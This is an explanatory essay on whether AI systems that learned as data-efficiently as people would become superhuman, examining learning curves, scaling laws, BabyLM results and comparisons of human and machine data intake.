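# Does human-level data efficiency imply superhuman ability in AI?

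## What data efficiency is

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how little data a learner, whether a person, an animal or a machine, needs to reach a given level of performance. People learn a language, or learn to drive, from a small fraction of the data that AI systems need for comparable skills. This gap has led to the argument that a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would exceed people in ability, because engineers could give it far more data than a person can live through. Whether this conclusion follows depends partly on facts about data and computers and partly on what "efficient" and "superhuman" mean. Researchers use both words in several senses that are easy to confuse.

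Much of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output. It reads text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Training means adjusting the weights in response to data.

### Learning curves

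A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the amount of data it has learned from. Psychologists measured the progress of telegraph operators in 1899, and in 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of an aircraft factory's output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Novikov (2026) collects these cases in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* and warns that in machine learning the term covers several different curves. Researchers plot performance against the number of examples, against the number of computing steps spent on a fixed set of examples, or against model size, data and compute together. Data efficiency concerns the curve that plots performance against the number of examples.

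Two learners can be compared by the ratio of the amounts of data they need to reach the same score, which can be read from their learning curves. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines a learner's efficiency at a given task and score as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach that score. Dorner compares data at a fixed score because comparing scores at a fixed amount of data is hard to interpret. Twice as many points in a video game, for example, may not mean twice the skill.

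The ratio can change with the target. Suppose learner A's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of examples, and learner B's is 1 divided by the fourth root.

| Target error | Examples A needs | Examples B needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

"A is a hundred times as efficient as B" is true at the 10% target and false at the other two.

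Real learning curves can even cross. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested a language model that received a few worked examples, either in its input or as training data for adjusting its weights. With four examples, the model scored 77.7% when they were in the input and 68.1% when a standard training method used them to adjust the weights. With 32 examples, it scored 89.6% and 90.5% respectively. Putting examples in the input is therefore more efficient for a target of 75%, but adjusting the weights is more efficient for a target of 90%, because accuracy from examples in the input had almost stopped rising after 16.

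*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) writes f(d) for the performance a learner reaches with an amount of data d. In the simplest case, a more efficient learner reaches f(k × d), where k is a constant greater than 1, as if it had k times as much data. In the general case it reaches f(g(d)), where g can be any increasing function with g(d) always larger than d. For the learners in the table, g(d) is d squared, so no constant factor describes them. An argument that multiplies a quantity of data by a single efficiency figure assumes the simplest case.

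In this model, higher data efficiency allows a system to reach the same performance with less data, or higher performance with the same data. The case for superhuman machines depends on the gain in performance, and Tucker and colleagues note that performance ceilings and diminishing returns can reduce this gain.

The shape of a learning curve also depends on the task. In Novikov's basic model, a learner masters a situation the first time it comes up. If all situations are equally common, the share still unmastered shrinks exponentially with more data. If a few are common and many are rare, the same learner improves much more slowly, along a power law, where every tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining error by the same factor. The model leaves out generalization from one situation to another, as Novikov acknowledges, and generalization is much of what distinguishes a good learner. Even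 so, the model gives a reason to be cautious about applying an efficiency ratio measured on one task to another.

### How language models use data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Each token supplies a small correction, and most of the text is used only once or a few times. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists 300 billion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, the model it introduces.

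In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task and receives only a score for the result, sometimes long after the decisions that led to it. Over many attempts, training makes the choices that tended to precede high scores more likely. A sample here is one step of the system's own experience, such as a frame of a video game. Dorner found that the largest experiments on Atari games grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, which is 47.6 years of play. For language models, the tasks are often programming problems. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how developers can have a thousand copies of a model try to build the same missing software feature, each in an identical copy of the program. The learner produces its own data, and the supply depends on how easily developers can reset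 the task and check the result.

### Total, marginal and in-session efficiency

Comparisons between machines and people can reach different conclusions simply because they count different data. Total efficiency is measured by all the data a learner has taken in since it began, while marginal efficiency is measured by only the data it needs to learn one more skill, given what it already knows.

An experiment by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, gives both figures. They pretrained a small language model on ordinary text and then trained it further on Python code. After 300,000 characters of Python, it predicted Python as well as a model of the same size without pretraining would have after about 300 million, roughly a thousand times as much. On the margin, the pretrained model was therefore about a thousand times as efficient. In total it was far less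 efficient, because the pretraining text came to 24 billion characters, about eighty times what the other model would have needed. The total figure is harsh on the pretrained model because it counts all of that text toward learning Python, although the model also learned a good deal of English from it.

The advantage of pretraining also shrinks as the amount of Python data grows. When Python is scarce, the formula that Hernandez and colleagues fitted implies that ten times as much of it divides the thousandfold multiplier by about 6.6. The team also found that pretraining harmed the smallest models when Python was very plentiful, an effect they named ossification.

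The same distinction applies to people. An adult who learns a card game in an evening shows marginal efficiency, since they already have decades of experience. Comparing that evening with a machine's entire training mixes a marginal figure with a total one. The measured gap between people and machines depends heavily on which count is used, and a fair comparison uses the same count for both.

A language model can also learn within a single session, from examples or instructions in its input, while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested this by placing typically 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task in the input. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, which gives a learning curve for in-context learning alone, and larger models gained more from them.

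Some people think this is the efficiency that matters. In Patel's account of their argument, training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions, so a model that was trained inefficiently may still learn quickly in use. But in-context learning has limits. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) points out that the context window, the maximum length of the input, caps the number of examples, and that long inputs add to the cost of every use. The model also loses what it learned when the session ends, unless another process writes it into the weights. Lasting learning after deployment is called continual learning. Patel thinks AI companies are wasting their most valuable data by doing without it.

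### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that most later work has used:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so confident, correct predictions bring it close to zero. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms,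 and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Suppose two learners have the same E and are large enough for the size term to be negligible. If they differ only in B, one needs a constant multiple of the other's data at every target. If their values of b differ, that multiple changes with the target, as it did for learners A and B in the earlier table.

All five constants are estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original results from a published graph and found that the first team's fitting software had stopped too early. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to smaller models and a newer collection of text, so its constants may differ from the others.

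| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.35 | 205 | 0.283 | 16,597 | 0.435 |

Predictions far outside the measured range are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used four published sets of training runs to search for other constants that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss at much larger scale differed by factors of 14 to 146 across these alternatives.

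The formula describes prediction error, which is different from ability. A model whose loss had fallen to E would be a perfect predictor of what people write, including their mistakes. Lower loss also doesn't reliably lead to higher test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. However, models with equal loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data, a finding that *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to rank models trained on the same text, but we can't use it to tell in advance which tasks a model will master or whether it will do them better than a person.

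### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D of them, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Compute efficiency is how little compute a learner needs to reach a given performance, and it can improve while data efficiency gets worse. For example, Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tests. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

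In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on compute. They trained models on the same text many times over, with a penalty on large weights up to thirty times stronger than usual to discourage memorization, and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the performance this method approaches as compute grows. Some of the data inefficiency of language models therefore comes from training choices that made sense when text was plentiful and compute was scarce.

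### Superhuman depth and breadth

*Superhuman* means better than the best people at a stated task. A chess program that beats the world champion has this superhuman depth, though it may be useless for anything else. Superhuman breadth means working at expert level in more fields than any one person masters. A system that could answer as well as a competent specialist in law, medicine and forty languages would have it, even without being the best in any of them.

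*A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between proficiency and versatility, but its standard is a well-educated adult, who is far below the best human in most fields. A system could meet that standard without being superhuman at anything. The distinction matters for any argument from data because the written record already contains expert knowledge from thousands of fields, more than anyone could read, but it is less clear that it contains what a learner would need to surpass the best expert in one of them.

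Some researchers would treat ability and efficiency as the same thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the usual definitions of general AI and proposes measuring intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. On that measure, a machine with human data efficiency would by definition be close to human intelligence, and more data would make it more intelligent only if the data also made it learn faster. If ability instead means the score a system reaches, and efficiency means the data it needed to reach that score, the link between them is an empirical question.

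## The argument, premise by premise

The argument from data has two versions. The supply version, already stated, is that a machine with human data efficiency and far more data than a person would become superhuman. The ordering version is that machines make up for inefficient learning with more data, so they reach human ability while still learning less efficiently than people, and are superhuman by the time their efficiency matches ours. Both versions follow from the same simple model.

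### Effective experience

Let D be the amount of data a learner takes in, and e the efficiency with which it uses that data. Multiplying them gives the learner's effective experience, X:

X = e × D

For a person, all three quantities equal 1 by definition. A machine that is a tenth as efficient therefore needs ten times as much data to reach X = 1.

Another of Patel's June 2026 essays, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives a rough idea of how large D is for current machines. Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and puts the training data of leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has 100,000 times as much data as the person. Other ways of counting give very different ratios, but this one is good enough to illustrate the argument.

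| Learner | Efficiency (e) | Data (D) | Effective experience (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very inefficient machine | 1/100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Less inefficient machine | 1/1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Machine as efficient as a person | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

At 1/100,000 of a person's efficiency, the machine already has as much effective experience as the person. According to the ordering version, any further gain in efficiency takes it past the person. At 1/1,000, it has 100 times the person's effective experience. The supply version relies only on the bottom row, where the machine is as efficient as the person and has 100,000 times the effective experience.

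X measures experience, and a large X doesn't by itself make a machine superhuman. To have superhuman depth, a machine must surpass the best people, who are well above X = 1 in their own field. Suppose we measure experience within a single occupation, so that a typical surgeon has X = 1 in surgery. If the best surgeon has ten times the experience and learns ten times as much from each operation, the machine has to beat X = 100.

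The distribution of the machine's data also matters. If it has 100,000 times a typical practitioner's data, spread evenly over 10,000 occupations, it has only ten times as much as a typical practitioner in each, assuming that nothing learned in one occupation helps in another. With human efficiency, it would then have X = 10 in all 10,000 occupations. That is far more breadth than any person has, but the machine would still have only a tenth of the best surgeon's effective experience in surgery. The model therefore supports superhuman breadth more easily than superhuman depth.

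### Access and performance

Better data efficiency lets more people and companies reach a given level of performance, because they need less data to do so. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect. Better efficiency also gives higher performance from the same data, which they call the performance effect. The supply version is an extreme case of the performance effect, in which efficiency rises to the human level while the amount of data stays at 100,000 times a person's.

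In a paper about competition between companies, Tucker and colleagues only partly agree with the common view that better data efficiency will help small companies catch up with large ones that own a lot of data. If every company has access to the same improved algorithm, the one with the most data still has the best system. Where a product is worthless below some level of performance, as with self-driving cars, an improvement may bring only the companies with the most data up to that level. Large companies also tend to have more customers and products, so the same improvement earns them more money.

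Companies with more data can therefore gain more value from better data efficiency than companies with less, even if their performance improves less. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time. Raising its accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

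The same reasoning can extend to a person and a machine, although Tucker and colleagues don't take it that far. If both learn equally well, the one with more data is ahead. But it doesn't determine how far ahead. A slight advantage over rivals can win a company a whole market, but a machine that is barely better than a typical person isn't superhuman.

### What the argument assumes

The model treats efficiency as a constant multiplier, which fails for learners like A and B in the earlier table. Tucker and colleagues also describe a form in which efficiency works like a fixed amount of extra data, c, so that a learner with an amount of data d performs like an ordinary learner with d + c. They suggest this form for transfer learning, where a system trains on one dataset before another.

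If people learn quickly mainly because of such a head start, the supply version is much weaker. Suppose evolution has given people the equivalent of 20 trillion tokens. A person with 200 million tokens of their own then performs about as well as a machine that learned from 20 trillion tokens without a head start. With the same head start, the machine would have the equivalent of 40 trillion tokens. It would be as efficient as a person and have 100,000 times as much data of its own, but its advantage in effective data would be a factor of about two, compared with 100,000 in the multiplicative model.

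The argument therefore depends heavily on where human efficiency comes from. The forum essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) attributes much of the apparent gap to priors, meaning what people already know or assume when they meet a new task. In one experiment it describes, researchers altered a video game so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked familiar, and the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Such priors could act like a fixed head start, but they could also make every later observation more informative, which would be closer to a multiplier.

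The argument also assumes that ability keeps rising with effective experience. Critics point to ceilings and diminishing returns. No amount of data helps anyone predict a fair coin toss, and in many tasks people may already be close to the best possible performance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a study of human expertise and how AI might improve on it, accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that they don't limit AI's abilities much in practice.

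Diminishing returns affect an efficient learner too. Under the scaling law, error falls as a power of the amount of data. A more efficient learner has less error left to remove, so another million tokens reduces its error by less than it would for an inefficient learner with the same amount of data. Tucker and colleagues write that each additional piece of data becomes more valuable if efficiency acts as a multiplier, which is therefore not true for every learning curve.

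The extra data must also be of the right kind. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things that D combines: quantity (more data like the data a developer already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills), and coverage (data on skills that were missing). For instance, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets may not show how an analyst builds one, and ten times as many would increase quantity without fixing the gap in coverage. Critics who doubt that human writing can teach a machine to surpass the best humans are disputing the assumption that the extra data will be of the right kind.

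Even the right kind of data may be impossible to get. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an ancient language, of which only a limited number of fragments survive. A scholar can read all of them, so a machine with the same data efficiency would have no more effective experience of the language than the scholar. In robotics, the data could exist, but collecting it takes time, wears out equipment and costs money. The 100,000-fold advantage is an average over all of a model's training data, and in some fields there is almost no advantage.

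Processing data also costs money, but the model has no term for this, and Tucker and colleagues deliberately leave the cost of computation out of theirs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most methods likely to close the gap would need more compute than leading systems use now. This is a problem for the supply version, which needs both high efficiency and a large amount of data. If learning as efficiently as a person took 100,000 times as much compute per token, a developer with a fixed budget could afford to give the efficient machine only as much data as a person gets, and X would be 1.

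Finally, the model assumes that nothing else limits ability. The scaling law already includes another limit, because the error due to an AI model's size remains no matter how much data it learns from. Some skills may also require practice. A participant in an online discussion of superintelligence argued that reading very fast gives a machine only theoretical knowledge, while real learning comes from practical experience, including setbacks. If so, a machine with a vast amount of text might still have to wait for experiments to finish or customers to respond.

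### Who has made the argument

It is unclear who first made either version of the argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early, related argument in *The Singularity* (2001), where he expected machines with human-level intelligence within thirty years. He thought such a machine could receive a 20-year education in a few weeks or days and then share what it had learned with other machines. This is mainly an argument from speed, because the machine gets the same education in less time. It becomes the supply version if the machine keeps learning, since at one week per 20-year education it could complete about fifty in a year.

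In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) estimated that copies of a future model, learning in parallel and sharing what they learned, could accumulate 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day.

In a later video for the website Big Think, Kurzweil discussed IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that had outscored the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He said that Watson got less out of a single page than a person would, but that it had read 200 million pages, and he expected its ability to read each page to improve. This example has the main elements of the ordering version: low efficiency, a huge amount of data, a superhuman result and expected later gains in efficiency. The evidence is narrow, however, because a quiz show rewards knowing many separate facts, and a large collection of documents is most helpful for that.

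Both versions came up in an online reading group on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The session *Superintelligence 6* covered a chapter on how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. One participant summarized a point from the book: a human-level intelligence that can read extremely fast will learn a great deal very quickly once it has internet access. This is close to the supply version. The participant then asked why the system wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level.

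In terms of the model, the objection is that D has already risen to 100,000 by the time the machine reaches X = 1, so no large reserve of unread text remains to produce a sudden leap. Another participant in *Superintelligence 6* drew the opposite lesson. A system with weak thinking but large advantages in other respects might work on improving its thinking, and once it could think as well as a person, its overall ability would exceed a person's. This generalizes the ordering version by replacing data efficiency with quality of thinking. The two replies are compatible, because better efficiency can still increase X even if the machine has used up the available text.

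Vladimir Nesov briefly stated the supply version in a LessWrong comment on the question *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*. Nesov thinks language models learn to talk sensibly as a side effect of learning to predict tokens, a different and harder problem, which would explain why they need so much data. If a model could use its understanding of human concepts to direct its learning at the right problem, its efficiency might rise dramatically, and with so much data available, its ability might too. Nesov says only that this "might" happen and adds that it probably isn't the main obstacle to artificial general intelligence at present.

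If Nesov is right that the inefficiency comes from training on the wrong problem, e could differ between tasks. A model could be very good at learning to predict text but poor at learning to hold a conversation. The gain would then come from changing what the model learns to do, using the same text as data.

A comment under Dwarkesh Patel's essay makes a broader version of the argument. It says that current models are already useful and powerful without human-level efficiency, which makes the prospect of efficient AIs that also have the advantages of digital minds "far scarier and wilder". Those advantages include speed, the ability to train on vastly more data and better coordination. Patel probably wrote the comment himself, since it replies to a reader's criticism of the essay and links to another essay on his site. It doesn't estimate how much of the danger would come from the extra data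 and how much from the other advantages.

Patel's essay also explains why inefficiency may not stop machines from reaching human ability. A model can read every public program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A person who had to do that before becoming a competent developer would never finish training. Another reader objected that more data without a better learning process would not take machines past people. That reader rejects the first step of the ordering version, in which the table's very inefficient machine reaches X = 1 through quantity alone.

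The research organization Forethought gives one of the clearest recent statements of the ordering version. It expects AIs to match human researchers at developing AI while still learning less efficiently than humans, because the AIs will have trained on orders of magnitude more relevant data. By matching human researchers, Forethought means that a company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. It expects human-like efficiency to come later, with the AIs' help. Forethought adds that the forecast becomes much less certain if matching human researchers takes another decade and a new approach to AI arrives first.

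### How the two versions come apart

In the model, the two versions are either both true or both false, as long as efficiency rises gradually. If the machine has R times a person's data, it matches the person when its efficiency reaches 1/R of the person's, and it has R times the person's effective experience when their efficiencies are equal. So for any R greater than 1, the machine matches the person before it becomes equally efficient.

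The two versions would differ if efficiency jumped suddenly. If a discovery raised a machine's efficiency from a millionth of a person's to the human level, a machine with 100,000 times a person's data would go from 0.1 to 100,000 times a person's effective experience. The supply version would then be correct, but the machine would never have matched people while it was inefficient. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that systems below human level might be unable to read at all, so the internet would be of no use to them until someone found the right algorithm. The participant conceded that the sudden change would itself need an explanation.

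The ordering version could also fail because some abilities depend on learning quickly. An engineer who repairs one-of-a-kind machines may see each fault only once, and a lot of data on other faults may not replace learning from the one at hand. The LessWrong poster whose question Nesov commented on considers it very plausible that sufficiently powerful systems would have to be more data-efficient than the brain. If that is right, machines can't reach human ability in general while they remain inefficient. They could still become superhuman once they were efficient, as the supply version predicts.

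Conversely, the ordering version could be right even if extra data were worthless above the human level, because machines can also make up for slow learning by working faster and running as many copies. A thousand copies of an AI might together do as much research as a team of ten people, even though each copy learns less well than any member of the team. If better efficiency then made each copy as good as a team member, the thousand copies would far outperform the ten people. The supply version would be wrong about individual ability, since each copy would be only as good as a person, but the machines as a group would have overtaken the human team by the time their efficiency matched ours.

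High computing costs could make the ordering version only partly right. Machines might reach human ability through cheap, inefficient learning, as it predicts, while efficient learning remained too expensive for developers to use on more than small amounts of data. The machines would then have matched people before learning efficiently, but would not yet have surpassed them when the first efficient learner appeared.

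The two versions therefore need different evidence. Past AI systems can show whether machines have matched people while learning less efficiently, and on which tasks. They can't directly test the supply version, because it depends on how a learner with human efficiency would improve with far more data than any person has had.

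## The gap between people and machines

Both versions of the argument need a standard of human efficiency, and estimates of how far machines fall short of it differ enormously. People are up to about a million times more efficient by counts of words and 17 million times more efficient by one comparison of driving practice, but machines are more efficient by one count of sensory data. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as data and what the learner has to achieve with it.

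### Counting words

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare the number of words a person hears and reads with the number a model trains on. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives Patel's estimate that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, which means models train on roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) estimated upper and lower bounds for human language input. Children hear from about 100,000 to a million words a month, depending on how much talk surrounds them. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year.

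| | Words by age 5 | Words by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 60 million | 400 million, including reading |
| Lower bound | 6 million | 30 million |

Frank compared these figures with the training sets of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which he put at 0.5 trillion and 1 trillion tokens, and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training sets have grown since. The largest open training set that *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists has 40 trillion tokens, or about 30 trillion words. That is 75,000 times Frank's upper bound for a 20-year-old and a million times his lower bound.

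A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can do far more than one trained on a trillion, so the growth of this ratio doesn't mean that models have become worse learners. A fair ratio would count only the text a model needed to first match a person at a stated task. For some abilities, this may be a small part of the total. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the internal mechanism for in-context learning forms after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, only 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for an adult. But the ability is only beginning to develop at that point, and people are much better at it.

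### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM contests, held every year since 2023, fix the amount of data and compare performance. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organizers rounded this up to 100 million for the main "Strict" track. The "Strict-Small" track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. More than half of the text the organizers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech.

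The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. On this test, a model trained on a child's quantity of words nearly matches an individual adult.

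The gap reappears on harder tests. Bazin and colleagues found that models barely beat chance at forming questions, whether they had trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Children handle grammar much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard around 50 million words. Because five times as much text made no difference to the models, these results can't show how much more they would need. Models also scored within a few points of chance on the 2025 contest's test of everyday knowledge. *Baby Scale* (2026), which used transcripts of videos recorded around individual children, similarly found that models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world.

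The winning models in the first contest, trained on 100 million words, outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, on the organizers' tests. That is an achievement for small-data training, but it also means the tests measure little of what the extra text provides.

Even the limit of 100 million words is disputed, because models read the same text many times. The early contests set no limit on repetition. Since 2025 the organizers have capped total exposure at 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same caps for this year's contest. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once, while a model that reads 100 million words ten times has practised on a billion words. The organizers argue that people also revisit their memories, although they consider dozens of repetitions implausible for a child.

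Progress has slowed under the tighter rules. None of the 2025 entries in the Strict track beat the best baseline, which was the previous year's winning design retrained within the new limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 contest, which added Dutch and Chinese. The best English BLiMP score on the contest's leaderboard in early May was 80.75% (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026), below the 86% from 2024. The limit on repetition may explain part of the drop, since the organizers had noticed in 2024 that more passes over the data raised scores.

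Frank (2023) suggested that the kind of language children hear might help explain their efficiency, because adults simplify it and respond to the child. So far, simplification doesn't seem to help machines. Two copies of the same model scored equally on BLiMP when one was trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children and the other on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and ordering training text from easy to hard hasn't consistently helped. But transcripts leave out the interaction, so adults' responses could still help explain children's efficiency.

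### Children speed up

In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026), Frank says that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produces nonsense after 30 million. The paper *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, August 2026) examines this difference more closely.

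Frank used parents' repeated reports of which words their children said, covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, but the estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, the chance two months later is 52% with κ at 1 and 73% with κ at 10.6.

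He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly they learned individual words. The models' κ stayed near 1. Each doubling of the data removed about the same share of the remaining error, as a scaling law predicts, whereas children learned more from each new hour than from the one before.

A single ratio can't describe the gap in word learning, because the gap widens as the child grows. Why it widens matters for the supply version. Frank suggests both that children's brains mature and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. If using known words is the main cause, data makes a learner more efficient, and a machine that learned in the same way might gain even more from extra data than the simple model predicts. There would be no such additional gain if the main cause is maturation. The study can't separate the two, because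 the children grew older and heard more language at the same time, and it stops at age three.

### Sensory data

Children learn words while looking, touching and moving, and a count of words leaves all of this out. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child takes in by age four. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in four years, which gives about 1.15 petabytes (1,150 terabytes). A body of text with 10 trillion tokens takes up only 20 terabytes at 2 bytes per token. By this estimate, a four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data as the text contains, and a twelve-year-old about 170 times as much.

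*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises three of these figures. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals from guinea-pig retinas, and their results suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see almost the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% more information rather than 100%. Text collections have also grown to 40 trillion tokens.

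| Estimate up to age 12 | Visual data | Text data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures | 3,450 TB | 20 TB | 170 |
| LeCun's vision, 2026 text | 3,450 TB | 80 TB | 43 |
| Revised vision, 2026 text | 300 TB | 80 TB | 4 |
| Revised vision, 2026 text after ideal compression | 300 TB | 20 TB | 15 |

The essay's best guess is the last row, which counts only the unpredictable part of the text, about 4 bits per token. By this count, a child takes in fifteen times as much data as a leading model, so the child is the less efficient learner if the two end up about equally able. But the comparison is uneven, as the essay acknowledges, because it removes the redundancy from text but leaves much of it in vision, where a child may look at the same room for hours. Fifteen is therefore probably too high.

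Patel counts very differently, estimating that everything a person senses by adulthood comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still far less than a model's training data. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second. To match 40 trillion by age 12, a child would have to take in about 200,000 tokens a second. There is no natural unit for deciding which count is right, because an engineer can make a visual "token" any size.

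Patel answers the sensory argument by pointing to blind people, as does the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in a comment on the LessWrong essay. Byrnes adds that people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly needed. Both treat this as common knowledge and cite no studies. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. If so, a person blind from birth would be more than a hundred times as efficient per byte as a sighted person of the same ability, which is a good reason not to measure data efficiency in raw bytes.

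The example shows that people can do without sight, but not that they could do without all their senses. A deafblind child still has touch, movement and other people. If the other senses together carry as much information as vision, as the essay suggests they might, a blind child keeps half of the data, not 1% of it. Patel's point about deaf people who sign and read is stronger because it concerns language itself. They become fully capable adults with far fewer than 200 million words.

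Training models on images as well as small amounts of text could test how much the senses help. Scientific American reported on a 2024 study that trained a model on footage from one child's head-mounted camera, and suggested that the right kind of data could greatly narrow the gap. The BabyLM results are discouraging so far. The only new entry in the 2025 track for text and images scored 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.7 for the best baseline. However, Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held entrants back.

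### What a genome can store

The human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model's weights, which weakens another defence of machines, that evolution has already trained people. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome allows a whole byte for each pair.) The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so even a genome that described nothing else would have only one bit for every 17,000 to 25,000 of them.

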